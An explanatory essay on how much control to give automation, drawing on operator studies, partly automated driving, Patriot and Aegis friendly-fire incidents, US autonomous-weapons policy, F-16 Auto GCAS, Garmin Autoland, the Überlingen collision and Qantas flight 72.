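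Endsley agrees with most of their criticisms but not this one. She considers the valve fault representative of many real automation failures, since the equipment that automation controls often develops problems. She has a point about real accidents. On the 737 MAX, for example, a bad sensor made MCAS do the wrong thing. But Wickens and colleagues are right about the experiment, because the faulty valve did not make the procedure software do anything wrong.

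The awareness measure is also doubtful. At the end of each scenario, operators judged how important various plant measurements were. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. By the end, the crew may also have worked out facts they did not know when the fault began.

With only eight crews, Jamieson and Skraaning could have detected only a fairly large difference, so their study is weak evidence that no effect exists. They also did not measure routine performance, which is half of the trade-off. Endsley adds that each crew met a stuck valve in all four scenarios, so it was unlikely to surprise them after the first. The crews also had no competing task to distract them.

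The crews' ratings supported the trade-off. With more automation, they reported worse cooperation with the system and more difficulty from being out of the loop, and these differences were clearer than the difference in awareness scores. Wickens and colleagues complain that Jamieson and Skraaning gave the ratings too little weight. Ratings can be wrong, and these may partly reflect dislike of an unfamiliar system. But it is odd to treat expert judgement as the study's main strength and then discount the experts' ratings.

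Jamieson and Skraaning have shown that the evidence on professional operators is limited, and that a rule based mostly on studies of students should not be treated as an established fact about control rooms. They have not shown that the trade-off disappears there. Wickens and colleagues have shown that the 2019 study was a weak test, but they accept that this does not make their own theory true for professionals, and they call the question open.

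Endsley goes further and argues that real accidents settle the question, because experienced crews have repeatedly failed to cope when automation surprised them. Accidents such as Air France 447 do show that expertise does not fully protect crews. Du, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Performance, workload, and situation awareness in manual and automation-aided rendezvous and docking*, likewise conclude from a study of spacecraft docking that automation can harm how well highly experienced operators function. But accidents cannot show whether the same crews would have done better with a little less automation.

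A better test would compare professional crews at several degrees of automation, measure their routine work, and then have the automation itself fail once, without warning. Each crew can be surprised only once, so researchers would need many more than eight crews, and few simulators are available for that long.

### Can a better display soften the fall?

Designers can also limit the cost of a failure without reducing automation, by showing the supervisor what the automation is doing and why. Researchers call this transparency. Wickens describes it as a possible "free lunch", because it might help people recover better without losing any of automation's benefits in routine operation. In the factory example, a display that cut the extra cost of a failure from £199,000 to £99,000 would move the break-even point from one failure in 200 shifts to one in 100.

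His best evidence comes from simulated air traffic control. An automatic aid advised 48 participants, all with some experience of the work, on how to keep aircraft apart. After several rounds of good advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would have put one aircraft in conflict with another. Controllers normally see traffic from above, with no picture of aircraft climbing and descending. Half the participants also had a side view that showed the aircraft's heights and the recommended path.

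Performance fell sharply at the first failure when participants lacked the side view, but much less when they had it. Participants with the side view also did slightly better in routine operation and answered more questions correctly about where aircraft were, so better awareness is the likely reason they performed better.

This result is encouraging, particularly because it comes from the first failure, when people are least prepared. But the side view mostly gave controllers information they had lacked, rather than showing the automation's reasoning. They could use it to check the advice themselves, and it might have helped just as much without automation. An explanation of why the aid had chosen a climb could instead have made bad advice more convincing.

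The experiment also did not test a lower degree of automation with the same failure, so it cannot show that transparency removes the trade-off. Wickens says the full experiment has yet to be done. Onnasch and colleagues had looked for a benefit from clearer displays across their 18 experiments and found none, though they had too few studies to rule one out. For now, the best-supported advice is to show supervisors the information they need to catch a mistake, not just a justification for the machine's choice.

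### Drivers who only have to watch

A partly automated car at SAE level 2 steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to supervise it constantly and be ready to take over. With the conditional automation described earlier, drivers may look away until the car signals them to take over.

*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants to compare level 2 with manual driving. It found no overall difference in mental workload, but drivers using level 2 looked at the road less and at other things more, by about half a standard deviation. They also looked more at things outside the car that were unrelated to driving, so checking the instruments doesn't fully explain the shift.

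The evidence on side tasks, such as using a phone, is weaker. Drivers did more of them with the automation on. The increase was large in simulators (0.76 standard deviations), but that figure comes from only three groups of drivers. On real roads, the increase was small (0.11) and not statistically significant. Vasta and Biondi also found signs that studies showing no effect on workload or side tasks had gone unpublished. They found no such signs for where drivers looked, so that is their most reliable result.

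Experience with automation may make drivers less attentive. In one of the road studies, drivers who already knew level 2 systems did more side tasks with the automation on, although drivers as a whole did not. In another, only experienced users found automated driving less demanding than manual driving. Experiments with newcomers could therefore underestimate how much attention declines after a year of ownership.

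Vasta and Biondi left out studies that covered only takeovers, so their results do not show how many seconds a distracted driver loses. But a glance at a touchscreen takes up part of the time available to take over before the driver begins to react.

Engineers call level 2 "partial" because the driver remains responsible and has to keep watching. But the car chooses and makes nearly every movement of the wheel and pedals, which puts level 2 on the wrong side of the boundary that Onnasch and colleagues identified. This level leaves drivers with monitoring, the part of the job that people do worst, and takes away the steering that would have given them a reason to watch the road.

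## Air defence: Patriot and Aegis

Air defence crews, unlike drivers of partly automated cars, can choose which part of the job they keep. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptor missiles towards them, and both let the crew raise or lower the software's share of the work. Their settings are very similar, but the two services have trained people to use them differently. Comparing the systems may therefore help separate the effects of a design from those of how an organisation uses it.

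Early anti-aircraft gunners had little to supervise, since each unit fired large numbers of shells at whatever threatened it. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, explain that missiles cost too much for this, so commanders had to pick the best-placed unit to fire one or two at each target. Computers took on much of that work, and from the early 1980s Patriot had decision-making software in the weapon itself. The three Army researchers think air defence has no alternative to automation because threats approach so fast. They also warn that nobody understands well what the supervisor's job involves or how to train people for it.

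### Matching settings

Patriot and Aegis both have modes ranging from one in which a person identifies every radar contact to one in which the software fires unless a person stops it. The table is based on a comparison by Kahn and colleagues.

| Division of work | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| A person identifies each contact | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Software identifies contacts | Automatic identification mode | Three rules, for querying contacts, identifying them and removing false ones |
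| Software picks out threats; a person decides whether to fire | Semi-automatic engagement mode | "Auto SM" rule |
| Software fires at threats that meet set conditions; a person can halt it | Automatic engagement mode | "Auto-Special" rule |

Part of the evidence for a contact's identity comes from identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. A correct answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the equipment at either end may be faulty.

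On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the semi-automatic settings are roughly level 5 and the automatic ones level 6. In both, the software has already classified the contact.

Aegis differs mainly in using written rules, which the Navy calls doctrines. An identification rule, for instance, labels a contact friendly, unknown or hostile according to its position, speed, course and IFF response. Crews can switch the identification rules on separately or together and can limit IFF queries to a certain area, so they can decide beforehand where each level of automation will apply.

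Suppose a ship expects low-flying missiles from the east. With invented numbers, its crew might write these rules before the watch begins:

- Send an IFF query to every contact within 100 nautical miles.
- Label a contact hostile if it approaches from the east below 1,000 feet, flies faster than 400 knots and does not answer.
- Alert the crew when a hostile contact comes within 30 miles, but leave the decision to fire to them.
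- Fire automatically if it comes within 10 miles.

A missile flying at 480 knots covers eight miles a minute. The crew would have two and a half minutes to decide while it flew from 30 miles away to 10, and the software would then have 75 seconds to stop it. By choosing the two distances, the crew also set how much time they and the software each have. The level of automation still rises during the attack, but at a point the crew chose before the attack began.

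### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, counted nine ballistic missiles aimed at areas Patriot was defending. Patriot destroyed eight and probably the ninth, and none caused damage or deaths.

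Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, killing three crew members. The system had classified one as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, the crew of a US fighter mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. According to Fox News, the battery had been tracking the fighter by mistake.

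The board identified three weaknesses. The military's IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Batteries received little information from other radars and command posts, so a crew could be "very much alone". The operating procedures were "largely automatic", and operators were trained to trust the software. New Lines Magazine also reports that the Tornado's transponder failed to identify it as friendly, and that the Patriot crew apparently lacked training and a piece of equipment that might have prevented the mistake.

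Automatic operation suits a heavy missile attack, when a crew has no time to study each contact. In Iraq, however, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of fighting, more than 4,000 for every missile engaged.

Because friendly sorties far outnumbered missiles, even a tiny error rate mattered. Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties, but there were only nine missiles to engage, so two of its 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. If 200 missiles attacked while 200 friendly aircraft were flying, Patriot would be expected to shoot down 0.01 friendly aircraft at the same error rate, or one for every 20,000 missiles. This calculation assumes that every flight was equally exposed, which cannot be right, but it shows how the same setting can be sensible in one war and dangerous in another.

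### Why confirmation did not restore judgement

Lowering the level of automation so that a person has to approve each shot does not rule out mistaken engagements. A person approved the shot in some of the 2003 incidents. Kahn and colleagues report that Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed an engagement against a wrongly identified contact.

The operator's approval came too late in the process to correct the mistake. Semi-automatic mode lowers the level of automation for firing, but the software still identifies the threat. An operator who sees an aircraft labelled as an incoming missile is deciding whether to shoot at a missile, and will usually approve. To catch the mistake, the operator has to doubt the label and have another way to check it. Patriot crews often had no good second source because IFF was unreliable and links to other units were weak.

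Suppose, for illustration, that the software mistakes one friendly aircraft in 20,000 for a missile. An operator with separate information who catches nine out of ten of these mistakes would reduce the error rate to one in 200,000, but an operator who approves everything would leave it unchanged and slow the response to real missiles.

Training made crews less likely to doubt the system. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, partly because a ballistic missile leaves so little time to decide. Critics cited by Kahn and colleagues said the training consisted of "rote drills" and gave little practice in judgement. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War also encouraged trust. Together these produced automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automatic system says or does despite evidence against it. If every contact labelled as a missile in a drill is a missile,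 the fastest crew seems the best, and crews don't learn to recognise a wrong label.

Automation bias may not fully explain the failure. A crew that trusts a label because it has no other information isn't ignoring contrary evidence. Both bias and missing information probably contributed, but the board noted that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. The difference matters because better training can reduce bias but cannot supply a missing IFF response.

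The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, and said this would require changes to the software, displays and training. That is sounder than lowering the level of automation alone, but it has a drawback. Hawley and colleagues note that crews had successfully engaged ballistic missiles while monitoring Patriot in fully automatic mode. If operators had stopped to check each missile, one might have got through, and commanders feared that some carried chemical warheads.

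The level of automation has to depend on something other than the software's classification of a contact, such as where the contact is or how many missiles are arriving at once. A system that fired automatically at ballistic missiles but needed human approval for everything else would not have protected an aircraft misclassified as a ballistic missile, because the mistake would also have selected automatic fire.

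### USS Vincennes

In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing nearly 300 people. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian fighter. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another US ship, USS Stark, a year earlier.

According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and showed it climbing, but the crew reported that it was military and descending. Unlike the Patriot operators in Iraq, who accepted wrong information from their system, the Aegis crew had the correct information in front of them and did not act on it.

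Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of bias against automation, but the crew may not have distrusted the system. Kahn and colleagues themselves write that the crew "did not seem to recognize" what it was showing. People who expect an attack can misread a number without distrusting the computer that displays it. If the crew believed that Aegis was reporting a descent, trusting it more would not have helped.

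More automation might have saved the airliner if a written rule had blocked fire at any climbing contact. But with a rule that treated an approaching aircraft as hostile if it failed to answer warnings, the system could have fired sooner. The accident is therefore a good reason not to assume that human control is safe, but it does little to support automatic fire.

### When should a crew assume the worst?

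The Navy already trained crews to be sceptical of their equipment. A 1991 manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues warns that IFF may be malfunctioning and recommends having as many aircraft as possible check an unidentified contact. But if time is short and there is no correct response, the crew "must assume that the contact is an enemy".

This can be a reasonable rule for protecting a ship. Suppose an unidentified contact is either a missile that would kill 40 sailors on average or a friendly jet with a crew of two, and that firing always destroys it. If *p* is the probability that it is a missile, firing costs fewer lives on average when:

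*p* × 40 > (1 − *p*) × 2

That is true whenever *p* is above about 5%, so a crew could be right to fire at a contact that is probably friendly. But if the contact might be an airliner with 300 people on board, the 2 becomes 300 and *p* has to exceed 88%.

The calculation leaves out many factors, including the chance that the ship can stop the missile later by other means, but it does show why one default cannot suit every place. A crew in a crowded civilian air corridor needs much stronger evidence before firing than a crew in empty airspace, and how much stronger should be worked out in advance, when there is no immediate threat.

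### USS Gettysburg

Just before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy Super Hornets that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first jet's two crew members ejected before the missile destroyed it. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target. Houthi forces from Yemen had been attacking the strike group that night, and the Gettysburg had identified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile.

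TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes repeated faults in the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system and in Link 16, a data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The people on watch did not know that IFF was not working. A radar plane overhead also had problems, and the Gettysburg had reduced its own radar coverage until shortly before the shots so that a helicopter could land.

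Air Force Times (2025) reports other mistakes from the investigation. Observers on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The crew had labelled the two jets "unknown" instead of "friendly", and investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that the identification systems were working. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group, and it took no part in planning that day's air strikes. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) summarises the findings, citing too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and poor cohesion in the group.

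The investigators held the captain responsible, concluding that his decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him. The Navy removed him from command the following month. The investigators' finding implies that Aegis did not fire by itself. But neither the Navy's summary nor the two press accounts specify which setting the ship was using, so it is unclear how much of the identification the software did.

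The ability to halt an engagement helped little here. The ship launched both missiles within about a minute. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The ship had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it. People can stop an attack in seconds only if they have been told in advance which warning is enough to act on without first establishing what has gone wrong.

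After the shooting, the Navy found that the IFF problem affected other Aegis ships. It has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults and started 15 training initiatives.

Two friendly-fire incidents in 2026 add little to the comparison, because the explanations given for them do not describe the part automation played. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the loss of three US fighters on 2 March to "Kuwaiti air defenses". This may not refer to Kuwait's Patriot systems, since Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that at least one Kuwaiti fighter jet was believed responsible. On 4 December a US F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. Slayton's *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (2026) reports the US military's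 preliminary explanation, "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft".

### What two services can show

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army organised itself to favour the system's decisions, while the Navy organised itself to favour human decisions. In an Aegis engagement, several qualified sailors take part in identifying a contact, and they can do this manually even in an automatic mode. If similar equipment produced different behaviour, training and procedures are a likely reason.

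However, the Patriot and Aegis cases differ in other ways that make them hard to compare. Patriot crews in Iraq were preparing for ballistic missiles, which leave less time to respond than most aircraft do. A cruiser has a larger crew than a Patriot battery and may have aircraft nearby that can inspect a contact. The accidents also happened years apart and involved different versions of the equipment.

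There is no good way to compare accident rates either, because that would require knowing how many friendly and civilian aircraft each system tracked, at which setting, and how often a crew corrected a mistake before anyone fired. Comparing death counts would be even worse, because the difference between three deaths and nearly 300 depends mostly on the type of aircraft hit.

The Gettysburg incident, which happened a month after Kahn and colleagues published their account, complicates the contrast between the services. The Navy supposedly favoured human judgement, yet the ship's crew believed their identification equipment was working when it was not, much as a Patriot crew might trust a label. The Navy had been warning sailors about faulty IFF since at least 1991, but these general warnings evidently did not keep the crew alert to this particular fault.

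The Patriot confirmations show that requiring human approval does not guarantee an independent judgement, and the Vincennes case shows that a crew can make the wrong decision even with correct data. These few accidents cannot establish which of the two services has the safer approach, or how many friendly aircraft another setting would have saved.

### What US policy requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which dates from November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The January 2023 version requires weapons with autonomous functions to have an interface that trained operators can readily understand. The interface must show the system's status and provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions.

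The directive's wording may have changed since then. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never before had a fixed revision schedule.

The requirement on switching functions on and off is useful but would not have prevented the accidents described here. Patriot crews could turn off automatic fire, and it was off in some cases when they approved the wrong target. The requirement to show the system's status is more relevant to the Gettysburg, where the crew needed to know that IFF had failed. Status has to include whether the information a function uses is reliable, as well as whether the function is on.

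Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the directive's definitions instead of replacing them. Any definition based on who gives final approval will be hard to apply to systems like Patriot. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot counts as a weapon under human control, but a researcher quoted by Kahn and colleagues considered such a system "de facto a fully automated system" when its operators are poorly trained.

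Other US guidance anticipates less human approval. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine describes people as initiating actions in current practice, and a Pentagon official said a human is always involved in critical operational decisions. Air defence crews have worked with both approval and monitoring for decades. Their experience suggests that moving from approval to monitoring may change a great deal if people were really checking before they approved, but less than it appears to if they were approving everything anyway.

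### Before the engagement or during it?

Crews can change the level of automation during an attack, when they know most about the situation but have least time to think. Hawley and colleagues describe switching Patriot from semi-automatic to automatic mode as trading control to the computer. The operator must then decide when to take control back, which is hard to do while dealing with incoming missiles.

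Rules written in advance get more careful thought because several people can debate them and engineers can test them on recordings of ordinary traffic. If a rule for automatic fire would have made the system fire on friendly jets in those recordings, the crew can tighten it before anyone gets hurt. The Defense Science Board's proposal for safe return corridors also relies on decisions made in advance. Pilots and air defence crews would agree on a route home, so a jet with a broken transponder would have another way to show that it is friendly. Planners would have to change the route often because an enemy who discovered it could use it too.

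Advance rules depend on conditions that may not last. On the night of the Gettysburg shooting, the Houthis responded sooner than expected, commanders reassigned jets, and identification equipment failed. A rule that labels silent contacts hostile becomes much more dangerous when friendly aircraft are silent too. Crews could guard against this by querying a known friendly aircraft at the start of each watch and at intervals afterwards. If it didn't answer, they would suspend any rule that relies on IFF.

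It seems better to set the main levels of automation before an engagement and allow only a few simple changes during it. Anyone on watch should be able to hold fire on a contact at once, without having to prove that it is friendly. Switching the whole system to a lower level is riskier, because a crew facing 20 missiles may not be able to approve 20 shots in time. The crew should raise the level only when a condition written down beforehand is met, such as a certain number of approaching missiles, because frightened people are likely to see more threats than there are.

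These precautions would probably have helped most on the Gettysburg, where an IFF check could have exposed a fault the watch did not know about. They might have helped the Patriot crews of 2003 less, because operators can hold fire only on contacts they have some reason to doubt, and a battery cut off from other radars had few ways to find such a reason.

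## When the machine is the fallback for the person

Unlike an air defence operator, who can hold fire when in doubt about a label, a fighter pilot who blacks out in a dive can do nothing, and the aircraft may hit the ground within three seconds. That is too little time to hand control to a person, so some aircraft reverse the roles, with the person flying and the machine taking over at the last moment.

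The US Air Force's F-16 fighter has a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which is designed to prevent crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 deaths, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. The pilot may have passed out under high g-forces, lost track of which way is up, or concentrated too hard on a target.

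Most earlier systems on fighters only warned the pilot, which is no help if the pilot is unconscious. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* argues that reducing accidents much further would require a system that also flies the aircraft out of danger.

### How the F-16 avoids the ground

The system runs in the background throughout the flight:

1. GPS gives the aircraft's position, and the software finds that position on a stored digital map of the terrain.
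2. The software predicts the aircraft's path and scans the terrain around it.
3. It works out whether the aircraft would still clear the ground if a recovery began now. As long as there is room to spare, it does nothing.
4. When there is only just enough room left, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.
5. Once the aircraft is out of danger, it returns control to the pilot.

Suppose an F-16 is diving at 250 metres per second, at an angle of 30 degrees, towards flat ground. The recovery takes one second to roll the aircraft upright, then pulls up with a net acceleration of 40 metres per second squared. With these invented figures:

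- Rate of descent: 250 × sin 30° = 125 metres per second
- Height lost while rolling: 125 metres
- Radius of the pull-up: 250² ÷ 40 ≈ 1,560 metres
- Height lost in the pull-up: 1,560 × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 210 metres

The recovery uses about 335 metres. With a margin of 15 metres, the latest safe moment comes at 350 metres, 2.8 seconds before impact.

A warning would have to come earlier because the pilot needs time to react. If reacting takes three seconds, the aircraft falls another 375 metres, so the alarm has to sound at 725 metres. But a pilot practising an attack might intend to start pulling out at 550 metres. The alarm would then sound on every run, even though the pilot would never get low enough to trigger the automatic recovery.

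### Why pilots accepted it

The designers ranked their three main requirements. First, the system must not do harm, such as putting a safe aircraft in danger. Second, it must not get in the pilot's way. Third, it must avoid the ground.

According to the FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction*, this ranking may seem strange, but people switch off a system that keeps interfering, and then it protects nobody. Unwanted recoveries could also distract or disorient a pilot. The drawback is that a system that leaves the pilot in control when the need to intervene is uncertain will fail to prevent some crashes.

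Late activation helped to win pilots over. Mark Skoog of NASA, who worked on the system, had to persuade them to give up control, usually for a second or less. In Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight*, he recalls them reasoning that a pilot with only a split second left to react had obviously misunderstood the situation, and telling him, "Take me out of the loop." Senior officers were harder to convince than the pilots.

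The pilots' reasoning is sound. A pilot diving from a great height may have a good reason that the software cannot detect, but there is almost never one for continuing toward the ground with less than three seconds left. The system therefore rarely has to overrule a sensible decision. Defence Blog reports that pilots can also override it.

But acting so late leaves little room for error. In the example above, a map that put the ground 50 metres too low would make the recovery start too late. Testing therefore had to be extensive. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that in one programme, an Air Force and NASA team flew about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours.

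### Counting the saves

The Air Force laboratory credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The count is undated, so the total may now be higher.

One of those pilots, from an allied country, lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes how the system detected the coming crash and rolled the aircraft upright.

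These counts are fairly good evidence because the system acts only when a crash is seconds away. But someone has to judge after each event whether the pilot would have recovered, and the counts leave out any crashes the system failed to prevent. The laboratory also states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths of this kind. Eleven saved aircraft are far too few to confirm such a precise figure.

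The US military is extending the system to more aircraft. The F-35 received it in 2019, and the US Navy will begin installing it on the Super Hornet and the Growler, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

### A button that lands the aircraft

Autoland, made by the avionics company Garmin, covers a different emergency, in which the pilot of a small aircraft can no longer fly. Someone on board can press a button to start it, or it can start by itself when the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft. It then chooses an airport, flies there, informs air traffic control, lands and tells the passengers how to get out. SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* dates its US certification to 2020. By October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft had it, but Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, found only one recorded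 use in a real emergency.

On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet. Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* reports that Autoland started automatically, and that the pilots chose to monitor it instead of switching it off because flying conditions were complex. The aircraft landed safely near Denver. Its operator said the pilots had put on oxygen masks at once and were ready to take over if Autoland malfunctioned.

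Controllers and reporters at first misunderstood what was happening on board. According to Dir.bg's Bulgarian news report *Автопилот за пръв път приземи самолет без човешка намеса*, the aircraft's automatic radio message announced that the crew were incapacitated, but the operator later denied that they were. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation* later carried a correction attributing the activation to a conscious decision by the crew. That is hard to reconcile with an automatic start, unless it refers to their decision to leave the system on.

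Low cabin pressure is a sensible trigger, since people at that height can pass out within minutes without oxygen. But it shows only that the pilots may be in trouble, and the radio message stated this possibility as fact. A controller who believes nobody on board can fly may stop trying to reach a crew who could help.

The landing succeeded, but a single case cannot show how reliable Autoland is. Two conscious pilots were also watching and could have intervened. Garmin designed the system for a harder case, in which a passenger is alone with an unconscious pilot.

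### Überlingen: two good orders, one collision

Unlike the King Air pilots, the crew of a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner had to choose between conflicting instructions on the night of 1 July 2002. Their aircraft collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft near Überlingen in southern Germany, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died.

Both aircraft had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend but leaves them to fly the manoeuvre. When two aircraft with TCAS come too close, their computers coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. The times below come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

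| Time (UTC) | Seconds to collision | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | 43 | Controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; both crews descend |
| 21:35:03 | 29 | Controller repeats the order to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:10 | 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
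| 21:35:19 | 13 | Boeing crew report their descent, but the controller does not hear them |
| 21:35:24 | 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

Either order would have been enough on its own. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS accurately. The BFU concluded that the controller's order, although late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted.

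The Tupolev crew had just begun to descend when TCAS issued an instruction to climb. A copilot with no assigned duties on that flight pointed this out, but the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The BFU believes the crew would have followed the TCAS instruction if the controller had not spoken first. Their manual prohibited manoeuvres contrary to one, but it also described air traffic control as the main protection against collisions. None of them had practised with TCAS in a simulator.

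The controller was in a poor position to help. A colleague had gone to rest, as was usual at night, leaving him to cover two workstations. Maintenance had disabled his visual conflict alert and, for a time, the direct telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried 11 times to call him. He also could not know which TCAS instruction the Tupolev crew had received, because they did not mention it on the radio.

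ICAO (2002) pointed out that its 1997 training guidance had told pilots to follow TCAS if a controller's instructions conflicted with it. But other ICAO documents left the decision to the pilot's judgement, and the BFU found the rules as a whole incomplete and partly contradictory. There had also been a warning in January 2001, when two large airliners nearly collided over Japan after a crew received a conflicting order from a controller and manoeuvred against TCAS.

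ICAO then strengthened its procedures, as its *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) describes. Pilots must follow the TCAS instruction even if a controller orders something else, unless following it would endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the instruction. Stall, wind shear and ground proximity warnings take precedence over TCAS.

Every crew has to follow this rule. The UK CAA's *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)* explains that a crew who ignore TCAS also limit the choices open to the other aircraft's system, which then works less well than if the first aircraft had no TCAS.

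Pilots do not always follow a written priority. The aviation journalist David Learmount describes a later near miss in which a Boeing 767 crew received a controller's order to climb just before a TCAS instruction to descend. They followed the controller and passed an Airbus A319 with 400 feet of vertical separation. As at Überlingen, the controller's order came first, and a crew already carrying out one plan may find it hard to reverse within seconds.

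The BFU recommended work on sending TCAS instructions to controllers automatically. A controller who knew about the conflict could then avoid repeating the wrong order, although pilots could still obey it.

If both aircraft had flown the TCAS manoeuvres automatically, they would probably have missed each other. But the Tupolev's commander might have overridden his system, since he believed the controller was right.

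### Qantas 72: a rescue from a stall that was not happening

False data can trigger an automatic manoeuvre, as happened on Qantas flight 72. On 7 October 2008 the Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia, under the control law that protects it against stalling. One of its three air data units began sending brief, false values to other systems. Some indicated a very high angle of attack, and after two minutes the flight control computers pushed the nose down.

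The captain pulled his stick back immediately, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It fell 690 feet before returning to its cruising height. The first drop threw almost everyone without a seat belt to the ceiling, and a second, milder one followed less than three minutes later. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the report of Australia's transport safety investigators, reports that at least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously.

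The computers checked for bad data, normally by averaging the first two angle-of-attack readings and using the third for comparison. If one of the first two differed greatly from the others, they used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked well against a single spike, but a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first could get past the check. MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX was much cruder, relying on one sensor at a time, but flight 72 shows that a design with three sensors and a sensible check can also fail.

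The ATSB knew of no other such failure in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340, and thought it very unlikely that the flaw could have caused anything worse. Airbus has since redesigned the check.

Nobody can count the stalls the protection has prevented, so a full comparison of its benefit and harm is impossible. But Air France 447 stalled after losing the same kind of protection, and 228 people died. If the protection prevents even one such accident, it is worth keeping despite the injuries on flight 72. Correcting the trigger, as Airbus did, was a better remedy than removing the protection.

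### When should the machine take over?

These cases suggest five conditions for letting a machine intervene: a narrow task, a reliable trigger, a brief intervention, one agreed authority and a way to override. The importance of each condition varies by system.

A narrow task makes the other conditions easier to meet. To avoid the ground, the software needs a map and the aircraft's position and movement, and the right response is nearly always to level the wings and pull up. Autoland has a much broader job, with more decisions that could go wrong. That risk is easier to justify because autoland should take over only when nobody can fly the aircraft.

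The shorter an automatic intervention is, the more important it is that the machine triggers it correctly. An override is almost useless in a one-second recovery because the pilot doesn't have time to judge whether the machine is wrong. On flight 72, the computers' first command lasted less than two seconds and still injured people. An override is much more useful during an Autoland descent, when pilots have minutes to notice a mistake. But if the override is too easy to use, a disoriented pilot could cancel a correct recovery.

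Everyone who can give an order, including people outside the aircraft, has to agree before an emergency on which instruction takes priority. The Tupolev crew had 36 seconds after the conflicting TCAS instruction, enough time to change course but too little to decide which instruction to follow.

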